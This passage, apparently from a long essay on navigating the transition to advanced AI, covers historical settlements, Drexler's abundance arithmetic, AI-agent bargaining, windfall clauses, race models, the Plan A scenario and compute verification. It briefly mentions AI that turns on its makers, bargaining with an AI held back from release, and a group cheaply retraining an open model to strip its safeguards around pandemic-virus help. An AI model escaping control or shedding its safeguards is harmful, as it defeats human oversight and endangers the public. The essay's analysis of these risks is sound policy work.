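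Earlier events may explain both the settlement and its survival. The United States could shape the system of 1945 because it had the world's largest economy and had just won the war. Historians can always trace the decisive moment further back in this way. The political scientist Gerardo Munck discusses this problem in *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*.

The record shows that a few months of negotiation can have effects for 80 years, including effects that hardly anyone would choose again. It is much weaker evidence of how often that happens. It includes no settlement that became permanent, and several of these ended within a single lifetime.

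### What would carry over to AI

Negotiations over AI would probably repeat some of this history. The leading countries would write the amendment rule so that nobody could change the agreement without their consent. If they included another country for a passing diplomatic reason, as Churchill included France, that country could keep its privileges long after people had forgotten the reason. Groups with a finished draft would have an advantage over groups with only a good idea. Negotiators might never settle the questions they left for later, such as who would supply inspectors or computing power.

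The atomic bomb made the UN Charter out of date within weeks of its signing. If governments signed a treaty shortly before an intelligence explosion, it could become outdated just as quickly, and its members might then use their vetoes to block changes to it.

The great settlements came after wars that had destroyed the old order and made it obvious who had won. Governments might instead have to agree on AI while the old institutions are still standing and the leading countries are almost level. That would weaken Ikenberry's bargain, which works best when one country is far ahead. It could also make the agreement fairer, since nobody would know yet who was going to win.

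Private companies would also matter more. Chesterman reports that they produced all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2022. He adds that organisations such as the UN are badly suited to including companies. Nuclear inspectors can look for a few rare materials and large, expensive facilities, whereas dangerous AI may be cheap and easy to hide. Chesterman thinks governments do not want an AI agency as elaborate as the one for atomic energy.

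Faster change could make AI settlements shorter-lived. Fixed exchange rates failed after 27 years because the world economy had outgrown them. If economies changed ten times as fast, a similar mismatch could develop in less than three years.

Better enforcement, by contrast, would make early decisions last longer. All the settlements in the table depended on governments that could stop complying, and Nixon ended the US promise to exchange dollars for gold in one televised speech. If AGI systems enforced a treaty, its members might not be able to stop complying, and they could be stuck with a hasty clause for far longer than the 81 years the UN Charter has lasted so far.

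## Can a shared vision of abundance change the path?

The diplomats of 1945 were dividing up a world whose wealth they could roughly measure, whereas governments that negotiate over AI might be dividing one that is about to become hundreds of times richer. If these governments all believed this, they might fight less over who gets what. Their expectations about the end state would then affect the route to it.

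Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, calls this kind of future "Paretotopia". Economists call one outcome Pareto-preferred to another if it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) describes a range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously. Billionaires could stay the richest and build starships, while the poorest people could have orbital spacecraft. Drexler argues that seizing everything would then be worth little more than getting a reasonable share, and that anyone who tried it would risk a conflict for that small gain.

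### Split or fight

Suppose two rivals each have 1 unit of wealth today, and AI is about to raise the total to W. They can split W equally or fight over it. If they fight, the winner takes W and the loser keeps 1. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth adds the same utility, however rich someone already is.

If W is 1,000, an equal share is about nine doublings of what each rival has now, and winning everything is about ten. A rival who fights risks nine doublings to gain one more, so it needs about a 90% chance of winning. If W is only 4, splitting gives one doubling and winning gives two, so fighting is the better choice at anything above an even chance. In general, fighting is better if the chance of winning is above 1 − ln 2 / ln W.

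With linear utility, the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, and the threshold is (W/2 − 1) / (W − 1), which never reaches 50%. Someone who cares only about status wants to be ahead of the other person, so for them an equal split is halfway between winning and losing, whatever the size of W.

| Total wealth (W) | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility | Status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 25% | 50% |
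| 4 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90% | just under 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 95% | just under 50% | 50% |

(The percentages are the chance of winning above which fighting pays.)

The top row shows growth of 50%, Drexler's stand-in for the growth people are used to. With that much growth, two evenly matched rivals would fight. With a thousandfold expansion they would share, but only if both have roughly logarithmic utility.

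In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler applies similar reasoning to great powers. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while domination is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. With these payoffs, a country should seek domination only if its chance of success is above 97.5%. Drexler adds that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred soil. If that satisfaction doubled the value of winning to 200, the threshold would fall to 65%.

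### Wants, strength and trust

So the argument depends on people's wants being at least partly satiable. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* considers what would happen if a few people wanted unlimited resources. While they held only a small share of power, they would have reason to trade, since war would hurt them too, and everyone else could keep them in check. But they would eventually want the resources that other people were living on, and then there would be nothing left to trade.

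Drexler hopes that great wealth would also soften competition for status, since large gaps between rich and poor could persist while everyone lived very well. In a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he accepts that people who value power over others remain a problem.

Sharing also requires that nobody has a decisive advantage when the time comes to share. Even with logarithmic utility, a country with a 95% chance of winning would fight for a total of 1,000 rather than share it.

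Even satiable, evenly matched rivals have to trust each other to keep the peace. Suppose that striking first wins 70% of the time, and that the odds are even if both sides strike. If the total at stake is 10, each side does better by striking, whatever it expects from the other. If the total is 1,000, holding back is better when the other side is at least 50% likely to hold back too. At a million, that threshold falls only to 44%. Abundance makes peace possible here, but rivals who each think the other will probably attack will still fight, even with a much larger total.

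### Bargaining by AI agents

Some people hope that AI could supply the missing trust, or at least make deals much cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately and both gain. In practice, finding the right people, agreeing on terms and enforcing them often costs more than the deal is worth.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent to bargain for them. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) The agent of a parent whose child has asthma could charge diesel lorries a fee to use the street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the fee. Krier thinks negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees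 might cost pennies, which would make a huge number of small deals worthwhile.

A resident could still hold out for an absurd price. To discourage this, Krier suggests that each homeowner privately state the lowest price they would accept. Software would then combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the deal goes through, everyone is paid at a common price, so a homeowner who inflates their figure mainly risks losing the sale.

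This idea has begun to appear outside essays. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, proposes agents that find partners, negotiate and check compliance on people's behalf. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity*, economists expect such agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, though they say much will depend on whether the agents work within one company's platform or across several.

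Easy bargaining doesn't settle who owns what at the start. A noisy bar must pay residents if they have a right to quiet; otherwise, they must pay the bar to keep the noise down. A poor farmer may accept a low price for the right to pollute the farm just because the farmer needs cash. Krier leaves these starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. After AGI, they would include ownership of AI systems and claims to other star systems, which would matter far more than any later bargaining.

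Krier also accepts that the state must still enforce contracts and stop people who want to release a pathogen, since nobody can sensibly bargain with them. But a government can break its own promises, because no higher authority enforces them. Krier hopes that public records and automatic audits would make broken promises harder to get away with. These measures would help against a corrupt official, but not much against a ruler whose army no longer needs people. That is a serious gap in a plan for rival great powers, whose promises matter most here.

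### Coalitions that are hard to attack

If promises are hard to enforce, rivals might instead make betrayal unprofitable. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* (Ammann 2026, written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5) describes coalitions of people and AI systems that bargain efficiently and spend part of the gains on shared defences, such as secure software and early detection of epidemics. As a coalition grows richer and safer, outsiders have more reason to join it and less reason to attack it. Ammann guesses that defence is strong enough relative to attack for this to work, provided that nobody gains a decisive advantage and AI progress stays fairly gradual.

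The gains needn't be equal. Suppose Alice starts with 2 units of wealth, Bob starts with 1, and both double their wealth each year. Alice always has twice as much, but Ammann points out that Bob is only ever one year behind her. That may be good enough for Bob, provided their wealth grows at the same rate. If Bob's doubled every 13 months instead, Alice would have eight times as much as him after 26 years, and he might worry about what she could do with it.

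Ammann also thinks that in a vast universe, those who fight over resources may lose more than they would by going elsewhere. A reader replied that algae spread into contested patches as well as the open water nearby.

Drexler's version of this argument relies on inspection. Countries often can't tell whether a rival's new weapons are for attack or defence, so each side's precautions frighten the other. AI could help design weapons that can only defend, and AI inspectors could confirm to both sides that the weapons can't be used to attack. Arms companies might oppose the change less because they would get plenty of work building these weapons.

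If one government understood this and its rival didn't, Drexler proposes that it put pressure on the rival, which he calls "coercive cooperation". Ideally, it would warn of the dangers of continuing the arms race rather than threaten punishment. But the rival might find it hard to tell such pressure from an ordinary attempt to get ahead, especially if the country applying it was already in the lead.

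### The last scramble

*Mapping Positive Visions* raises an objection that applies to all of these proposals: what prevents a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives? The deals and defences aren't ready yet, AI is advancing quickly, and everyone can see that what they hold at the end of this period may determine their share for a very long time.

The arithmetic above helps explain why people would scramble for a larger share. With logarithmic utility, going from half of everything to all of it is one doubling, which adds the same utility whether the total is 4 or 1,000. Abundance therefore doesn't make the larger share less valuable. It deters fighting because a fighter has more to lose, but it doesn't deter people from enlarging their share in low-risk ways, such as buying up chips or land.

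*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a peaceful scramble of this kind. Households expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date, after which wages will go to whoever controls the AI. The richer a household is on that date, the more AI labour it gets. Being 10% richer brings 10% more AI labour in the main version of the model and 46% more in a harsher one.

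Every household therefore saves heavily. Since they all do it, none gains an advantage over the others, and all are worse off because they have consumed less. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when households aren't competing for AI labour. Maresca's households have logarithmic utility too, and they know that AI will make the economy grow much faster, but they still compete by saving.

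The model assumes that everyone believes the forecasts of AI specialists, though Maresca says the average household probably doesn't. It also leaves out violence, so it may understate how bad a scramble between countries could be.

Drexler has a partial answer. He notes that most people would be much more eager to double an income of $100,000 than a windfall of $100 million, although logarithmic utility treats the two as equal. If people's wants level off that quickly, they have much less reason to scramble for a larger share. Suppose wealth of *x* is worth 1 − 1/*x* and the total is 1,000. Going from half to all is then worth one five-hundredth as much as the first doubling, and fighting is worthwhile only with a better than 99.9% chance of winning. The argument therefore depends more on how fast wants level off than on how large the abundance is. Wants may level off very fast for someone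 buying a house, but they may hardly level off for a government that wants to be safe from its rivals, because its safety depends on its strength relative to theirs.

### Promising to share

Another answer is to settle each household's share of AI labour in advance. In Maresca's model, the scramble disappears if every household will get the same amount, because greater wealth would no longer bring a larger share.

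A windfall clause is a promise of this kind by a company, which agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The promise is cheaper to make early, when a windfall is still unlikely. For a company with a 5% chance of a windfall, promising to give away $1 trillion costs $50 billion on average, but once the chance reaches 90%, the same promise costs $900 billion. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) mentions a related proposal for a "Windfall Trust", which would hold a share of the returns from AI for everyone alive. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI.

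Sharing the prize could also make the race itself less dangerous, according to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, whichever of two countries deploys it first. If it works, the first country gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If it causes a disaster, each country loses *D*. A country that expects its rival to deploy anyway gains 80 on average by going first, and its expected loss from disaster, 0.2 × *D*, is the same either way, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. If *D* is above 400, both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each still hurries to be first.

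If the winner must hand over 40% of the prize, going first is worth only 16 more than going second. If the prize is split equally, going first has no advantage, and even a small benefit from waiting is enough to make a country wait. Tan recommends combining shared prizes with legal liability for unsafe deployment, and doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race if the winner still took everything. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough danger can keep both sides cooperating, but only if they choose before the race begins.

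Sharing may not remove the whole incentive to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two reasons why competing labs move faster than labs that coordinate. Speed improves a lab's chance of winning, and each lab bears only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If every lab had the same chance of the prize however fast it went, only the second reason would remain. With five labs, a month's delay would still have to be worth five times as much for one lab to choose it alone as for all five to choose it together.

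Promises to share also face the credibility problem that Krier describes. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit an ordinary shareholding instead. The public seems to have noticed that companies' plans can change. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A law or treaty would be more convincing than a voluntary clause, as long as the winning company or country was still too weak to ignore it.

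A windfall clause shares money but not control. A country might gladly accept a tenth of its rival's profits and still build weapons, because the rival could stop paying.

### Do visions change what people do?

All this assumes that a picture of the future can affect present decisions, and sociologists of technology have good evidence that it can. Harro van Lente and others describe how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people expect a technology, firms work on it for fear of falling behind, and their efforts help the prediction come true. Moore's law is a familiar example. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. Chipmakers came to plan their products around this pace, and from the 1990s they drew up joint roadmaps to maintain it.

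Moore's law did get rival chipmakers to coordinate, but they coordinated on speeding up progress. Their example gives no reason to think that a vision of abundance makes competitors share.

Dario Amodei also seems to think that visions matter. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) explains that he wrote his earlier essay "Machines of Loving Grace", about the good that AI could do, partly to give people "something inspiring to fight for". He thought that both enthusiasts for faster AI and people worried about safety had failed to do this. He also calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling, so he expects gloomy visions to affect behaviour too. This is good evidence of what he intended, but we can't tell from it whether any reader acted differently.

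A vision of abundance also has to be shared, and at present it isn't. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compares surveys of Anthropic's staff and of American adults. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought so about theirs.

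The researchers also put the answers into an economic model. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median staff member's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. If growth continued at the staff's rate, the economy would become a thousand times larger in about 44 years; at the public's, it would take about 131. A politician whose voters expect the slower growth has little reason to give up anything today for a share of that larger economy.

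The surveys point to another problem for Drexler's plan. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So as the public comes to believe in powerful AI, many people may expect to lose their jobs before they expect to get rich. Paretotopia requires them to believe both that the wealth is coming and that they will receive a share of it.

Anthropic's staff already expect rapid growth, yet they work for a company that is competing hard to build the technology. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that expecting abundance is enough to make people worry less about who builds it first. It doesn't prove that their beliefs made them compete, since people with those beliefs are more likely to join such a company.

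Drexler relies on preparation as well as inspiration. In the 2018 talk, he said that serious policymakers could not yet discuss realistic forecasts of AI. He wanted experts from rival countries to meet unofficially, start from milder assumptions such as cheap solar power and widespread automation, and draft agreements that would suit everyone from the American military to the Chinese Communist Party. The drafts would then be ready when events gave governments a "hard shove". The State Department's early draft of the UN Charter is a good precedent for drafting agreements in advance.

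### Racing towards abundance

The same vision could make the transition more dangerous. In Tan's example, the gain from going first is proportional to the prize, so if the prize grows from 100 to 1,000 and the winner still keeps it all, the gain grows from 80 to 800. Telling rivals how much wealth is coming, without settling how they will share it, gives them a stronger reason to hurry.

Falling behind in a race also seems to make people take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Participants who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. The paper also cites earlier concerns that talking about AI as a race could undermine cooperation. A two-player game is very different from a contest between governments, but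 researchers could use the same design to test Drexler's idea by varying the size of the prize and the loser's share of it.

The promise of abundance also gives people a respectable reason to rush. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If AI could eventually prevent all of those deaths, each month's delay would mean up to 5 million more deaths. But if that delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, it would save more of the 8 billion people alive today than it lost. Someone who has heard only about the cures will overlook the lives that a delay could save. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents both sides, linking to "Machines of Loving Grace" for the good that self-improving AI could bring and warning that such AI might increase the risk of humans losing control.

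The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would appeal to a shared danger instead of a shared prize. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence with the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Countries that join out of fear don't have to agree on how to divide the gains. But Tan's argument suggests that fear may not hold a coalition together once members expect somebody to defect, because each member would then see racing ahead as the better choice, however large the danger. An agreement based on danger would still need inspections, and probably a promise about who would benefit if the members later decided to go ahead.

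## Strategic questions that end-state visions leave unanswered

Most descriptions of a good world skip the years before it exists, which is when inspections and promises to share would take place. Positive visions "tend to lack a theory of transition", according to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*. Norman expects most of the bad outcomes to begin during the transition, when a last scramble for power could happen, and thinks choices made then will determine which future we reach. That makes the transition the most actionable part of any vision, since people today can affect who controls the first automated AI laboratory but can't run a court in another star system. Norman suspects that most visions leave the transition out simply because it is so hard to reason about.

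At least one recent vision includes a path through the AI transition. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full version of Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI companies publish their research, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Progress pauses in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said the team sees a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. These odds are low, but few other visions are specific enough for anyone to estimate their odds.

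### Seven questions

Anyone who tries to write down the years in between soon has to answer these:

- Who decides, and from what position of power?
- What must exist before what?
- Should AI go faster or slower?
- Who enforces the rules before the enforcer exists?
- Which steps cannot be undone?
- Who loses, and why would they consent?
- What is the fallback?

Visions of an end state make it easy to overlook how the people in power got there. For example, many people favour "democratic, multinational development of AGI". The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that someone who tries to write a story in which this happens may discover that they had little in mind beyond "democracy good". They would have to explain which countries take part and why the leading company would give them its models. "Beating China" has the same problem. The essay quotes the writer Gwern,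 who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China its technology, or just enjoy the economic growth until China caught up.

People also avoid the question of who decides by making assumptions about institutions. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, describes an optimistic outlook in which AGI's arrival changes every question of political governance. Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, criticises the opposite assumption, that today's laws and regulators will carry on much the same. Some forecasters assume institutions will stay the same because they can't tell how institutions will change, but Dickens points out that this is still a prediction.

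A description of a finished world has no dates, so it hides problems with the order of events. While drafting Plan A, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. The team then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify it, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

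An end-state vision also doesn't specify whether reaching it takes five years or fifty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, replied in a 2026 report that "pace" is vague. IFP would set thresholds for severe risk and, if research crossed one, encourage companies to move computing power and staff into safety work or into getting existing AI to more users. AI research would then slow down while hospitals got AI sooner. Even Plan A's "slowdown" includes economic growth of about 85% a year by the early 2030s. So people who agree on an end state may still disagree about which parts of AI to speed up.

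The mechanisms that keep an end state in place don't exist until it is reached, so someone has to enforce the rules without them during the transition. Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began are destroyed by design, which removes much of the reason to cheat. Destroying them is also the plan's fallback.

A vision that describes only success makes it easy to overlook the need for a fallback. On Borretti's map of possible futures, a failed agreement to stop superintelligence takes the world "back to the start". Kokotajlo thinks the starting point would be different, because a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. A hundredfold increase would take about five years at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI companies.

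A description of the end also doesn't show which steps people could have reversed, and people may not know this beforehand either. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert. The fallout caused deaths and gave more than a thousand people serious radiation exposure. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the yield estimate and not in that calculation.

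Descriptions of a good future rarely mention who loses on the way there. In Plan A, leading AI companies give up their secrets and much of their profit, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, though a citizens' dividend supports everyone. Séb Krier, who imagined bargaining between AI agents, asked why China would consent. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the present situation is terrible for China and will look worse as American AI improves. But the more convincing this argument is, the harder it is to explain why the United States would agree. Kokotajlo answers that Americans are also in danger, both from AI that turns on its makers and from a president or company that uses AI to end democracy.

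### Five visions, seven questions

The table applies these questions to Norman's five families of vision. Entries in italics are conditions or criticisms from the survey, and the others are inferences from how each vision is meant to work.

| | Abundance | Liberal pluralism | Waypoints | Bargain with AI | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | *People with a head start may lock in their advantage* | *People disagree about when protecting someone becomes imposing values* | *Nobody knows who could declare the reflection finished* | *The AI may make the only offer* | *Programmers choose the starting conditions* |
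| What must come first? | *Tools for making deals, before anyone has a decisive advantage* | *Defences against misuse, or spreading power may fail* | *Safety, which may need the decisions people meant to postpone* | *Leverage, perhaps while humans can still refuse to release the AI* | A way to check the result, *which nobody has* |
| Faster or slower? | Slow enough for the tools to keep up | Slower until the defences work | Slower, *unless human influence is fading fast* | Slower, if release ends the leverage | Slower until someone can check the result |
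| Who enforces rules at first? | *Nothing clearly prevents a last scramble* | *Not specified* | *Nothing clearly prevents a drift into lock-in* | *Perhaps nobody, unless the AI gains by keeping its word* | *A "Last Judge" with a veto, if that safeguard works* |
| What can't be undone? | The first division of resources | Possibly the choice of enforcer | *Large decisions made for safety* | *The bargain, by design* | Giving the AI enough power to act |
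| Who loses? | *Those who start behind* | Rulers who want to keep their subjects | People who bear the cost of delay | *Humans who wanted more than a bounded share* | *Anyone whose preferences don't count* |
| What is the fallback? | None given | *Centralised power, ideally in the right hands* | None given | Not releasing the AI, while that is possible | *The process stops if it finds no agreement* |

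All five visions seem to require AI to slow down at some point, or at least to wait for something else to catch up, but nothing in their descriptions of the end state suggests this.

Extrapolation has the clearest fallback, but it may need a drastic first step. Borretti expects that an AI aligned to an impersonal system of values would first stop anyone from building a rival, perhaps by putting everyone under surveillance and destroying AI chips. If so, a system designed to find out what humanity wants might have to impose such measures before it had found out.

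### A right to leave, worked backwards

Liberal pluralism depends on the rule that anyone may leave their community. Suppose that in 2045 a woman wants to leave a community whose ruler commands an army of robots and wants her to stay. She needs a place that will accept her, something to live on, and somebody who can make the ruler let her go.

Countries now admit migrants partly because they need workers. If AI does nearly all the work, a newcomer may be only an expense. And anyone who lives on a dividend paid only to residents can leave only if they are willing to be destitute. A workable right of exit would therefore include a duty on other countries to admit people, and payments that continue after they move. Governments will probably be more willing to accept this duty while they still need workers.

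The right to leave also needs an enforcer. Norman observes that cooperation under abundance could enforce itself, because everybody gains from it, but that exit rights have no such mechanism. A ruler may gain a lot by ignoring them. The least centralised enforcer would be a coalition in which all the other communities defend anyone who is kept from leaving. If they all join, the coalition is stronger than any ruler with less than half the world's military power. But some will not join. If communities with only 60% of the remaining power do, a ruler with 37.5% of the world's total can defy the coalition.

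The coalition has to be ready before any ruler is that strong. Suppose the most powerful actor starts with a quarter of the world's military power, and AI then makes it grow relative to everybody else combined:

| Its relative strength doubles every | Can defy a full coalition after | Can defy a 60% coalition after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 years | 8.5 years |
| 2 years | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
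| 6 months | 9.5 months | 5 months |

Growth as fast as in the lower two rows might begin once AI fully automates AI research, and Kokotajlo's median date for that is the end of 2028. The deadline would then fall between mid-2029 and early 2032.

By then, the coalition must at least be able to detect a ruler's growing strength early, and much of that strength would come from computers. According to a brief news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the technology to verify a deal without trust would take one to two years to develop. If it takes two years, plus another year to install and test, a project that began now would finish at the end of 2029, in time for the later deadline but about six months too late for the earlier one. People who expect AGI around 2050, like the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, could wait until the late 2040s to start.

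Starting early is fairly cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add 0.1–1% to its price. (The coalition would need other ways to find soldiers, missiles and robots.)

Some verification work could start now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would be a more advanced option. Other designs are at an earlier stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* invites criticism "on the drawing board" before anyone tries to break the system in a laboratory.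 IFP wants the US government to help companies build shared test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

The coalition also has to avoid becoming the tyrant, since heads of government would presumably run it, and they are involved in most of the risk that nonplus estimated. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests using several suppliers of military AI and giving several branches of government oversight of it. That would make it harder for one leader to take control of a member country's army.

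Inspections bring a related danger. Nielsen finds that surveillance has helped make aviation, nuclear technology and buildings safer, but gives the watchers power over the people they watch. Nielsen would rather build limits into the technology than trust the authorities. For example, a nuclear inspection could confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Nobody yet knows how to build such limits into surveillance in general.

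Space settlement creates another deadline, because the enforcer would have to travel with the first settlers, under terms agreed before they left. If a community settles 100 light years away, a call for help takes a century to reach Earth, and rescuers need at least another century to arrive. Someone deciding whether to move there would have to rely on century-old news, and the community would keep changing for at least another century before they arrived.

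So a liberal who wants people to live as they please has reason to care about chip inspections and portable dividends in the 2020s, which would be hard to guess from a description of the end state.

### Plans go out of date

These dates depend on invented growth rates and one person's forecast, and every route plan has a similar weakness. Krier dislikes detailed scenarios because they fix their assumptions early and can make a story seem more coherent than it is. He thinks a grand plan leaves too little room for trial and error, and he would rather let societies muddle through that way, with special precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

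The Plan A team replies that its proposal allows ten more years for trial and error. It also compares its scenario to the plans for the Normandy landings, which the planners knew events would not follow exactly. Plan A would leave plenty of room to experiment with AI, but only after rival powers reach a huge agreement that nobody can test first.

The AI Futures Project admits several other drawbacks. A story has to pick one path, so it can't easily say that something happens "with 38% probability". Writers may become more confident without noticing what they glossed over, and people tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily imagine. The group treats a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, like a builder's blueprint, which should be necessary but not sufficient for winning a contract.

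Scenarios also become outdated quickly. Plan A's agreement comes in 2029, just after Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of AI research, so the plan already depends on progress being slightly slower than he expects. A Lawfare podcast invited him to explain why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

Dickens gives a more modest example: some animal charities plan to train their staff to use AI. That training will become less valuable as AI gets easier to use, and will lose all its value if AI replaces the staff. Readers disagreed about what to do instead. One doubted that anybody can foresee which technologies will arrive, since someone in 1965 would have been baffled by a future with powerful computers in every pocket and nobody travelling beyond the Moon. Another argued that if the future is that strange, little people do now will predictably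 improve it, so they should plan for the more ordinary futures.

Borretti's map is less likely to go out of date because it has only six questions, such as whether AI becomes superintelligent, whether people align it and how many such systems there are, and no timetable. Without a timetable, though, nobody could use it to work out when to start building an enforcer.

### What helps on most routes

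If people can't predict which route the transition will take, they can look for measures that would help on most routes. Norman's main candidates are tools for reasoning, forecasting, negotiating and coordinating. Abundance needs these tools to make bargains possible, pluralism needs them to let different communities coexist, and waypoints need them to help people reflect. Even humans bargaining with an AI would do better if they had good negotiating tools while they still had some leverage.

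Suppose a measure designed for one scenario would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points in that scenario and have no effect elsewhere. If the scenario has a 10% chance of happening, the measure raises the overall chance of a good outcome by two points. A negotiating tool that adds only four points, but does so in scenarios with a combined probability of 80%, raises it by 3.2 points. But the same tool might also help a group of plotters coordinate. If it lowered the chance of a good outcome by ten points in the remaining 20% of cases, its overall benefit would fall to 1.2 points, less than that of the specialised measure.

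CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* tests policies against five scenarios to find robust ones. IFP instead sets criteria, including that a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely. Its 23 recommendations include some that would be useful on almost any path, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre, and better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics.

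The value of some of IFP's other proposals depends more on the route. For example, IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain time and leverage for managing the risks. That may help if the United States uses the time well. But a longer lead would also weaken the incentive to share, which comes from neither country knowing who will win, and it could bring the United States closer to a decisive advantage. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power might reasonably leave tighter controls off the list.

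Nielsen puts more weight on defending society as a whole, as we do against fire. We protect ourselves from fire with measures like better materials, alarms and building codes, not by making safer matches. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures. Nielsen thinks safeguards inside AI models are similarly limited, because people can often remove them cheaply. One research group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

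Nielsen has no complete programme for defending society and says nobody else does either. But like Drexler, Nielsen wants ideas to be ready before a disaster makes governments willing to consider them.

Nielsen also doubts that technology follows a fixed course. Some early inventions may have been nearly inevitable, but the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never build most of them. Which ones they build depends on their ideas and institutions, and each new one may bring unforeseen dangers. A civilisation would therefore have to make itself safe again and again, and if AI replaced humanity, the AI would face the same problem with its successors. If that is right, even a world that reached its chosen end state would need a way to decide what to build next.
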